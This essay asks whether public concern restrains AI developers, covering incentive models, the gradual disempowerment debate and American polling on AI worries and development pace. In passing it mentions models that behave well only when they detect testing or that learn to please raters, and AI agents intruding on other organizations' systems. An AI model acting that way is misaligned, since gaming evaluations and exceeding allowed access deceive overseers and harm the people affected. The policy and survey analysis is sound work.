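# Whether public concern about AI keeps developers aligned with public values, and what surveys show

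## How public concern could restrain AI developers, and why it might not

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) means worry about the technology or a wish to see it restrained, whether people report it in surveys or act on it. Surveys find it in many countries, usually together with support for regulation. AI developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, compete for customers and investment. A developer that releases a strong model before its rivals can expect more of both, which creates pressure to release quickly. Whether public concern can offset this pressure depends on how it leads to consequences that the companies notice, even though the worried people often have no dealings with them.

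### What "aligned" means for a company

AI researchers usually speak of model alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what its makers or users intend. Even this narrow definition leaves open whose intentions count. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where its goals include the welfare of everybody it affects. The paper gives two hypothetical cases. Ted builds a tool to screen résumés and leaves out race because he wants no racial bias, but the tool picks up the bias anyway from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and continues to run it after finding out that it sharply increases political polarization. The system does what he intended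 but harms other people.

Developer alignment is agreement between a developer's conduct and public values, meaning what a population wants AI development to respect. That conduct includes decisions no model makes, such as how long a company tests before a release or which bills it lobbies against, so progress on model alignment does not necessarily bring developer alignment. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) makes this point about institutions generally, arguing that a system that serves its operator perfectly can still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with everyone else's. It gives an example of how a user's desire for meaningful connection gets lost when the platform tracks daily active users, advertisers track impressions, and investors track quarterly revenue.

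Public values are not the same as what customers want. Someone may scroll for hours and regret it, and a paying customer may want an unrestricted chatbot that other people would prefer nobody had. Public values also differ between groups, so a developer's decision can please one group and offend another.

Misaligned incentives reward a developer for acting against public values, for example by releasing a model before testing it well. Developers themselves have acknowledged this danger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which the company worried about late-stage work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people) "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

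### Aschenbrenner's argument

In March 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), argued that society would force even a developer with no interest in safety to take it seriously. Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, was writing for people who wanted to build AGI quickly, whether to beat China or because they liked the products. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

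1. Society cares a lot about safety. People would not let a company deploy a system that they believed had, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity.
2. The response grows as AI advances. Forecasters tend to picture today's world with one very powerful model added, and they leave out how everybody else will react.
3. By the time such a model exists, journalists, employees, company boards and governments will all demand confidence that it is safe.
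4. Existing methods cannot supply that confidence, because they rely on people to supervise the system, and people cannot supervise work that is too complicated for them to follow.
5. A developer that is unable to show its system is safe will therefore be unable to deploy it, and anyone who wants to win the race should invest much more in alignment.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends mostly on the claim that the response will grow, which he supports mainly with an analogy to Covid. In February 2020, he and others despaired that society was ignoring the virus, and a few weeks later the United States went into lockdown. He saw early signs of the same thing in AI, such as the front-page coverage of Microsoft's misbehaving Bing chatbot. He expected the response to be a "dumpster-fire" rather than intelligent, and allowed that it might achieve nothing. But he thought it would probably be intense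 enough to obstruct deployment, and that even if this happened in only half of possible futures, a convincing solution to alignment would be worth a great deal of money.

The analogy is good evidence that public attention can move fast. It is weaker evidence about where attention lands. Covid filled hospitals within weeks, and governments already had public-health powers to use. A dangerous AI system might give no such signal before its release, and in 2023 few governments had powers designed for one. (The AI agent incidents of 2026 later gave the prediction a partial test.)

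Readers who replied to the post accepted many of these steps but doubted the conclusion. They mainly objected that commercial pressure rewards systems for appearing to do what users want, whether or not they actually do it and will keep doing it as they grow more capable. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and a system that has learned to please the raters can score as well as a trustworthy one. The critics expected developers to spend whatever it took to avoid another Bing embarrassment, but they did not expect the market to fund research on less visible problems, such as a model that behaves well only because it can tell that people are testing it. Worse, success at preventing visible failures could lead developers to believe wrongly that their systems were safe in other ways.

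The replies also distinguished deployment from development. Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly about deployment. Writing good rules about which products a company may sell is difficult but possible. Regulating which systems it may train is much harder and would need far-reaching laws, though the critics think such rules will eventually be necessary. Blocking the sale of a model doesn't prevent someone from stealing it beforehand or limit what the developer does with it internally.

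Another reader objected to the talk of beating China, which American AI companies often use to argue against regulation. Aschenbrenner's later writing supports this objection. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of the essays he published in 2024, he came to expect that the American and Chinese governments would "wake up" to superintelligence and devote massive resources to winning. He still wanted heavy spending on alignment, so the essays don't flatly contradict the earlier post. But a society that takes AI seriously can demand speed as easily as caution, and the 2023 argument works only if it demands caution.

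### Markets, liability and regulation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield asked why companies in most industries make their products safe, and whether the same reasons apply to AI. They name three sources of incentive: markets, liability law and regulation. Customers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one will pay less for the dangerous one or refuse it. People injured by a product can sue. Regulators can fine a company or impose requirements on it. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain by reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason drug companies don't race to skip safety tests is that these three forces have made failures expensive enough. Public concern could influence AI developers mainly through the same forces, but each has a weak point.

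Market pressure can restrain AI developers only if customers can judge safety. Airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and buyers of AI face the same problem, since even specialists struggle to explain a neural network's decisions. Customers could wait to see which products fail, as they reasonably might with household appliances, but this is a poor method when a failure may be irreversible.

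Liability works best when the injured party can identify who caused the harm. Much of the harm from AI falls on people who never bought it. For example, courts buy software that predicts whether a defendant will offend again, and the defendant suffers if the prediction is biased. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to a single company. Others could be too large for any company or insurer to pay for.

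Officials need a detailed understanding of AI to regulate it well, they tend to move slowly, and companies can relocate to countries with looser rules. Little regulation aimed at AI existed in 2019. There is more now, but these difficulties remain.

Competition makes all of this worse when being first brings an advantage. An early developer can lock in customers who find switching inconvenient, and can secure scarce data, hardware and talent. If one company cuts safety testing to move faster, it improves its expected position at its rivals' expense, which gives them a reason to cut testing too. If they all do, the result is a "race to the bottom" in which they finish in about the same order as before, but with riskier systems.

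Askell and colleagues present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They note that first-mover advantages do not always exist, and that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In those cases, speed matters less and the pressure to race eases. They also assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it true.

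### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the weaknesses easier to compare. A developer can release a model now or spend three more months testing it. Releasing now gains the developer an extra G = $500 million. The model has a dangerous flaw, and if the public learns of it and can punish the developer, the developer loses L = $2 billion in customers, damages and fines. The chance of that, p, is 40%. The expected loss is p × L = 0.4 × $2 billion = $800 million, which is more than G, so the developer keeps testing even if nobody there cares about safety. With these values of G and L, the developer releases now if p falls below G/L, or 25%.

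When public concern about AI grows, more reporters investigate and more employees speak up, which raises p. More customers and legislators are also ready to act, which raises L. In these terms, Aschenbrenner claims that as AI advances, p will approach 1 and L will grow to the whole value of the product.

Now suppose the flaw is hard to see, so p is only 10%. The expected loss drops to $200 million and the developer releases, even though the public is just as worried as before. Developers also have some influence over p, because they do much of the research that would reveal the danger. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 paper on deployed systems, argues that commercial labs may have reason to avoid studying or publicizing whatever could hurt the adoption of their products.

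Next, suppose p is back at 40% but the harm falls on outsiders, who have no subscriptions to cancel and can only sue, for a total of $500 million. L, the cost to the developer, is then three quarters smaller, even though the harm may be as great as before. The expected loss is again $200 million, so the developer releases.

In the final case, L is $2 billion again, but a rival is certain to release its own model now. If the developer waits, it loses $900 million because customers settle in with the rival. If it releases too, neither company gets a head start. Releasing now gains the developer $900 million compared with waiting, which is more than the expected loss of $800 million, so it releases.

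| Case | G ($m) | p | L ($m) | p × L ($m) | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 40% | 2,000 | 800 | Waits |
| Hidden risk | 500 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 | Releases |
| Harm to outsiders | 500 | 40% | 500 | 200 | Releases |
| Rival about to release | 900 | 40% | 2,000 | 800 | Releases |

If the rival faces the same potential gains and losses and both companies release, each expects to end up $800 million worse off than if both had waited. But if each trusted the other to wait, neither would want to release first, because a head start worth $500 million does not cover an expected loss of $800 million. The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, so it makes sense that Askell and colleagues include high trust between developers among the factors that help them cooperate.

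Trust no longer helps once the risk is also hidden. With p at 10%, a developer that releases while its rival waits comes out $300 million ahead. If the rival releases, releasing too costs $200 million, while waiting costs $900 million. Each company does better by releasing whatever the other does, but when both release, each ends up $200 million worse off than if both had waited. A promise between the companies would do little to prevent this. They need something that binds both, such as a law with inspections and penalties, and public concern that pushes one company at a time will not bind both.

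### The four conditions

The example assumes a public that is ready to punish. In practice public concern changes what a developer does only if four conditions hold:

1. People hold the view in question.
2. They rank it high enough to act on it.
3. They have a channel, meaning a route by which their concern can impose a cost on a developer.
4. They can impose a cost that outweighs the gain from the conduct they object to.

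Surveys measure most directly whether people hold a view, but even those results need careful interpretation. A majority can worry about AI without a majority wanting to slow it down. Pollsters report a margin of error, which estimates how much a result is likely to be off because of chance in drawing the sample, but it does not cover errors caused by the wording of the question.

An issue's priority, which political scientists call salience, is how highly people rank it against other issues when they vote, buy or protest. The main finding of Pepper Culpepper's *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), which studies how managers influence the rules of corporate control, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When few people are paying attention, companies with expertise and lobbyists mostly get their way. AI has been closer to that situation than surveys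 of public worry suggest. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a Punchbowl News poll of senior congressional staff, 6% put AI and data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the November midterms, while 93% put inflation and the cost of living there. These are staffers' guesses about voters, but legislators act on such guesses. Priority can also rise quickly. In a poll that Gizmodo covered in *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen faster than any other over the previous year.

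Culpepper and Taeku Lee, whom Grossmann (2026) interviewed for *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, find that corporate scandals can often mobilize the public enough to overcome business power, as they did after the financial crisis. But mobilizing the public does not guarantee good policy, and some opponents of AI regulation argue that it leads to worse policy.

Public concern can reach AI developers through customers, courts, laws, elections, local permits and the developers' own staff. Some people have none of these channels. A Kenyan who fears an American company's model, for example, has no vote in American elections. Governments can also close a channel, for instance by preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Developers can use the same channels as their critics, including by funding a super PAC, a US political committee that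 may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Public opinion's general record of influencing policy is not very encouraging. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that interest groups appear in histories of policy change nearly as often as legislators and administrators do, and that public opinion plays a comparatively small direct role. Democratic feedback also takes years or decades, as Edelman and colleagues point out, and AI developers release new models far more often than that.

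The essay *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* argues that public opinion is most effective at blocking things, and cites the failed attempt to repeal Obamacare and the defeat of the Keystone XL pipeline. If this is right, a town that wants to refuse a data center has an easier task than a movement that wants Congress to create a new regulator. The essay adds that public resistance can work even when a particular measure fails, because developers notice the hostility and prepare for the next attempt.

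Many apparent successes of public pressure cost companies too little to change their conduct. According to the same essay, corporate lip service still has some value. BP kept selling oil after rebranding itself as "Beyond Petroleum", but such public commitments give activists and investors something to hold a company to, and ExxonMobil published climate risk reports in 2018 after sustained pressure from investors. The essay concedes that AI companies could respond with "safetywashing", the equivalent of greenwashing. In the example, a reassuring statement costs almost nothing, and if it calms people down, it lowers L while the developer's conduct stays the same. G also rises as AI becomes more profitable, so a penalty that deterred a developer one year may be too small a few years later.

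### Could the public lose its leverage?

All four conditions depend on citizens being able to withhold their money, votes or work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this may not last. People influence large institutions explicitly, through controls such as voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because companies need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. An institution that depends on people has reason to keep them reasonably content, but that dependence weakens as AI replaces human labor and judgment. Many separate decisions to use a cheaper or better machine would be enough to cause this, without any system seizing power. Losses of influence in one area also lead to losses in others, since economic power shapes culture and politics. The authors fear that people will eventually lose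 their influence irreversibly.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with rentier states, which live on income from oil and so need their citizens' work less. The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The argument rests on such governments being less accountable to their people, and that depends heavily on the institutions a country starts with. Norway, for example, was an established democracy before it found oil and remains one.

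Critics have challenged the thesis on several grounds. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economics blog Marginal Revolution expects AI to be decentralized, with many owners and many checks and balances, and objects that the paper has no model of AIs colluding against humans. The collusion objection is partly misplaced, because the mechanism works through competition and doesn't require collusion. The point about decentralization is stronger, because citizens who own capable AI systems keep some bargaining power.

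*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if wages vanish, people will own the capital, and that if AI systems somehow earned their own income, governments could tax it at more than half and distribute the proceeds. The author thinks extreme concentration of power among a few owners, executives and officials is likelier than the disempowerment of all humans. In a world that has solved technical alignment, he puts the latter at about a tenth as likely as either such concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a fairly persuasive answer to Kulveit and colleagues, but it gives little reassurance that public concern would restrain developers, because the public would lose its leverage whether power went to a few hundred people or to machines.

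Public concern could also restrain developers through politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues do not deny that elections will continue, but they doubt that the results will keep binding a state that no longer depends on its voters. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more persuasively that their scenario treats people as onlookers. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811–1812 to the Hollywood writers who struck partly over AI in 2023. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may organize better than weavers could. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that current protests are too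 small to halt the spread of AI.

Whether resistance works depends partly on when it comes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that society can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, with help from AI and a better understanding of the problems. *Token Taxes* urges legislatures to tax AI now, before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. The two papers disagree about whether people will still be able to make a government act once the problem is obvious.

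## What American surveys have found since 2018

To find out whether more people are worrying about AI, pollsters have to ask similar samples the same question at different times, and few American surveys of AI have done this for long. How pollsters find respondents also matters. Some recruit people at random, so that nearly every adult has a chance of taking part and the margin of error has its usual meaning. Others take volunteers from online panels and weight the answers until the sample matches the census on traits such as age, sex and education. Volunteer samples are cheaper and can be huge, but volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting cannot fix.

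### A baseline from 2018

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. They published the results in January 2019. In their *Topline questionnaire*, they described AI with everyday examples, such as spam filters and movie recommendations, and then asked whether people supported developing it. About 41% supported it, 22% opposed it and 28% took neither side.

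Zhang and Dafoe also asked people whether they agreed that AI, robots, or both together require "careful management", showing each person one version of the statement at random. Of those who saw the version about AI, 84% agreed and 4% disagreed. Few polls find such broad agreement, but this statement is easy to agree with because "careful management" could mean anything from a company testing its own products to a government banning them.

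The survey also asked each person how much confidence they had in five randomly chosen organizations to develop AI in the best interests of the public. Half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and 49% had that much in the US military. The figure was 44% for tech companies as a group, but 19% for Facebook. It was 40% for non-profit AI research organizations, and the questionnaire gave OpenAI as an example of one.

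On a parallel question about who could be trusted to *manage* AI, 42% of respondents trusted tech companies, while 27% trusted the federal government and 27% trusted state governments. Americans in 2018 wanted AI to be managed carefully, but they had less confidence in the governments with the legal power to do it than in the companies those governments would be managing.

### Concern rose in 2023 and then leveled off

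The longest series on public concern is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew, a nonpartisan polling organization, asks a randomly recruited panel whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* breaks the same series down by age. The last four columns give the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

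| Survey date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| Dec 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| Aug 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| Jun 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| Jun 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

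Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the "more concerned" share rose 14 points in less than eight months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey, so the rise coincides with the months when most Americans first heard about chatbots. A change in wording does not explain the rise, because the question was worded the same way in December 2022 and in 2023. The 2021 question had included a short description of AI programs that later ones lacked.

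Since 2023 the total has stayed between 50% and 52%. The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so there is no sign of a further rise. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Pew Research Center emphasizes the young adults, whose growing distrust of AI had already made headlines, but the fall in the older group is almost as large and largely explains why the total did not move. Margins of error are wider for age groups than for the total, though both changes look too big to be chance.

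Aschenbrenner predicted that society's response would grow as AI advances. AI models became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, but the proportion of Americans who were mainly concerned did not change, which counts against a simple version of the prediction. However, the survey question does not measure how worried the mainly concerned people are, so someone who was uneasy in 2023 and frightened in 2026 would have given the same answer both times.

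Answers to other questions did change. In August 2024, 64% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. In June 2026, 71% did. The increase was larger among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

Concern has also become less partisan on this measure. Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned since 2021, but by June 2025 the shares were almost equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces Pew's findings.

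### Most Americans want more regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked members of a randomly recruited panel about AI regulation twice in 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 took part both times. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in the first survey and 68% in the second. In each survey, 8% said it had done too much.

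The increase is too small to count as a trend, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. Following only the people who answered twice gives a more precise estimate, a rise of 3.4 points, but that interval still just includes zero. The share who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative did not clearly change either, at 42% in the first wave and 39% in the second. Of the answers Annenberg compared, only those about building data centers nearby clearly shifted toward opposition or in any other direction.

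Majorities in both parties wanted more regulation. The "too little" share rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, and it stayed at 61% among independents. The figure for independents is uncertain because the group has only about 160 people and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release on the first wave, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, gave it as 72%. The difference may arise because the later tables count people who named no party as independents.

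Some people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. Among those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said the government had done too little, compared with 83% of those who expected it to be very negative. In the first wave, 52% said the federal government should take the lead, 15% chose the states, and a third were unsure.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also tested how partisan AI has become by asking whether Kamala Harris would have handled each of eight policy areas better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gap was 75 or 76 points.

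Many people's opinions also seem unsettled. The Annenberg Public Policy Center calculated the correlation between people's first and second answers, where 1 means that everyone kept the same relative position. For AI's expected effect on the country, it was 0.64. Many people had changed their answers within four months, but the changes mostly canceled out. Some of this is ordinary carelessness in filling in surveys, but it suggests that majority support for regulation is less firm than the stable total makes it look.

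The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University, collected three waves of data between October 2024 and August 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* compares the latest wave, of 5,154 adults, with a late-2024 survey of 4,767. The project uses a volunteer sample, so small changes mean little, but some of the changes are large. The share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, and the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Half of adults said they were worried, and the share was nearly the same, 48%, among people who use AI every day.

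In the latest wave, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. This question is harder to agree with unthinkingly than the 2018 one about careful management, because its wording implies that regulation might slow innovation. Support for strict regulation was again similar in the two parties, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans.

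Yet Republicans are now more likely than Democrats to have confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans did. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while the national figure barely changed. The reversal came after Trump replaced Biden as president, and voters often judge an industry partly by the politicians who seem close to it. If that explains the reversal, confidence could shift back after another election. Support for strict rules seems to depend less on who is in office.

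### What people worry about most

In late 2025 YouGov asked 51,993 people aged 16 and over about 20 possible harms, in a survey that Anthropic (2026) commissioned and published as the first *Anthropic Public Record*. People flagged the harms that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. The share who were at least "somewhat worried" was highest for job loss (64%), followed by cognitive dependency, meaning that people become unable to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%). Job loss was the top worry in every state and in both parties.

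The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey produced a different ranking. It asked whether AI's effect over the next ten years would be positive or negative in each of 13 areas, covering some in the first wave and some in the second. Respondents were most negative about personal privacy, where 69% expected harm, followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Medical research was the main exception, with 57% expecting AI to help and 16% expecting it to do harm. The two surveys do not really conflict, because a person with no children can expect AI to be bad for children without listing that among their own fears. It would therefore be a mistake to quote either ranking as the definitive order of American worries.

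In an October 2026 survey of over 7,300 adults, people expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). Their overall sentiment scored 42 out of 100, which is slightly negative. The expectation of growth without jobs helps explain another Annenberg result, that only 19% expected AI to be good for "the economy". Many respondents probably took the word to mean their own prospects rather than national output. Personal fear is less common than general pessimism, however. Of the employed people in Annenberg's first wave, 41% were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

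People express concern about children most clearly when they say what they want done. Anthropic asked how involved the government should be in eight areas, and majorities favored more than a minimal role only in privacy (56%) and child safety (52%).

Deliberate misuse worries more people than AI acting on its own. Respondents to the Anthropic survey were more often worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Anthropic's summary implies that between a quarter and a half of Americans have at least some worry about a rogue AI, since every harm on the list worried at least a quarter and only three worried a majority. The order was much the same in 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe's *Topline questionnaire* asked how likely 13 problems were to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. About 58% gave AI-assisted surveillance at least a 60% chance, and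 about 58% did so for fake and harmful content, compared with 46% for AI systems that fail to follow human values.

Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the public's apprehension comes partly from a sense that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. That sense can include a belief that nobody is in charge of where AI is going, even among people who don't expect a system to disobey or seize power. Worries about what AI will do to people are also common. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 69% of respondents expected AI to weaken bonds between people and 64% expected it to undermine their sense of purpose. The report describes respondents as US adults in some places and as adult chatbot users in others, so those figures may leave out people who avoid the technology.

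Survey evidence on public concern about extinction is thin and old. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that could do nearly all economically important work better than people. About 12% thought the effect would be extremely bad, possibly including human extinction. Their list of 13 problems also included failures of critical AI systems, which they told respondents might kill at least a tenth of humanity. 37% gave this at least a 60% chance of affecting large numbers of Americans, the lowest share for any of the problems. That is still very high for a disaster on such a scale, and I would not take it literally, because many respondents were probably thinking of the power cuts and hospital failures mentioned in the same item.

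### The public and the people who build AI

Pew asked the public and AI experts the same questions in 2024 and published the comparison in April 2025. It surveyed 5,410 adults from its random panel and 1,013 experts living in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. The experts included academics as well as company staff. The results below all concern the next 20 years. They come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, and, for the first row, from The Next Web (2026).

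| Expectation | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the United States | 17% | 56% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| Fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| More jobs | 5% | 19% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public, but twice as many of them expected fewer jobs as expected more. They shared the public's pessimism about AI's effect on elections and personal relationships. In both groups, more people feared that regulation would be too weak than that it would go too far.

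A newer comparison looks at one developer's own staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared American adults with employees of Anthropic, where the study was done. The design appears in a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from a volunteer panel in August 2026, and 1,334 employees from all departments answered an internal poll in the same month. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. They disagreed about what comes next:

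- 39% of the public and 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.
- 5% of American workers and over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.
- Among people who use AI at work, 26% of the public and 59% of staff said it cut some tasks to a quarter of the time or less.

The researchers calculated the public's 39% after leaving out "don't know" answers, an option Morning Consult offered and between 12% and 21% of people chose, depending on the question. As a share of everyone asked, the figure is between 31% and 34%. Anthropic's staff had no such option, though they could skip questions. They are also not typical of other people, because those who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to join an AI company, and employees see its newest models before the public does.

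### Differences in forecasts and differences in values

People can disagree about AI because they expect different outcomes or because they judge the same outcome differently. If two people disagree only about how many jobs AI will eliminate, they can find out who is right by waiting. But if both expect AI to cure several cancers and eliminate a fifth of office jobs, and only one of them welcomes this, more evidence about AI's abilities will not settle their disagreement.

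Sacher and colleagues mostly measured how the forecasts of Anthropic's staff and the public differ. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the connection was about equally strong in each. Anthropic's staff expect more capable AI than the public does, but they do not seem more optimistic about how it would affect employment. The researchers did not ask how much unemployment respondents would accept in exchange for faster growth, which would reveal a difference in values.

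The answers to Pew's questions mix forecasts with values. An answer about whether AI will lead to fewer jobs is a forecast. An answer about whether AI's effect on the country will be "positive" depends on both what respondents expect and whose gains and losses they count, so we cannot infer from the 39-point gap between experts and the public how far their values differ. Experts are also more likely to have careers that benefit from AI, which could influence both their forecasts and their values.

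Other questions bear more directly on values. Rutgers asked who or what should decide whether someone gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make any of these decisions alone, and about half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) wanted it to have no role. Doubts about accuracy must explain some of this opposition, but perhaps not all. In Anthropic's survey, nearly half of respondents wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even on the tasks they thought it could do best. People were more willing to accept AI where they thought it was competent, so some of them would accept better systems. The rest apparently object to something other than poor performance.

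Who should make decisions about AI is also partly a question of values. Of the people Anthropic surveyed, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. In 2018, Americans trusted tech companies much more than the federal government. The surveys' wording and samples differ too much to measure how far trust in companies has fallen, but companies no longer lead the government. People could object to a developer making these decisions even if all its forecasts about its models were right, because being right about AI does not give a company the authority to decide for everyone else.

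Forecasts can change quickly. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% when Morning Consult repeated its questions in September 2026. If the public came to share the staff's expectations, the link between automation and unemployment suggests that it would worry more about jobs. That link comes only from comparing different people at one time, and people who change their minds about AI's abilities may not adopt the fears of those who already held that view. Still, it gives developers little reason to expect that the public will worry less once it understands the technology as they do.

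## Five polls on the pace of AI, and how wording changes the answer

Polls about the pace of AI show more directly than polls of general concern what the public would press a company to do. Several American pollsters asked about pace in 2026, most of them in September and October, after AI agents had intruded on other organizations' computer systems and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five of these polls. The share of people who said that AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%.

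| Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample and margin of error | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Sept 24–27 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | What should US companies do about developing powerful AI systems? | Stop until their safety can be evaluated 30%; slow down until then 47%; keep the current pace 14%; move faster 5%; no answer 4% |
| Economist/YouGov | Oct 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly 71%; about right 21%; too slowly 1%; don't know 7% |
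| AP-NORC | Sept 24–28 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | Too fast 64%; about right 27%; not fast enough 8% |
| Fox News | Jan 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 59%; about right 33%; too slowly 6%; don't know 1% |
| CBS News/YouGov | Sept 16–18 | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | Stop 12%; slow down 43%; keep the current pace 37%; speed up 7% |

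The Economist, AP-NORC and Fox polls asked people to judge the pace of AI, while CBS and Quinnipiac asked what companies should do about it. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a slowdown, for example because they expect China to carry on regardless. The party breakdowns suggest that some Republicans hold both views. In the first three polls, between 54% and 59% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, but only 41% told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. President Trump had rejected a slowdown a few days before the CBS interviews, which may have lowered that figure. Quinnipiac did not publish a party breakdown for its question.

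Fox asked about the use of AI, which could make people think of a chatbot at work or in a classroom, while the other pollsters asked about its development. Fox also interviewed people in January, months before most of the agent incidents, so its lower figure could reflect the date, the wording or both.

How a poll treats undecided people can also change how many appear content with the pace of AI, even when the share saying "too quickly" is similar. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% for "too quickly", almost the same as AP-NORC's later result. But Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it, which left 19% saying that the pace was about right. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about 65% of AP-NORC's.

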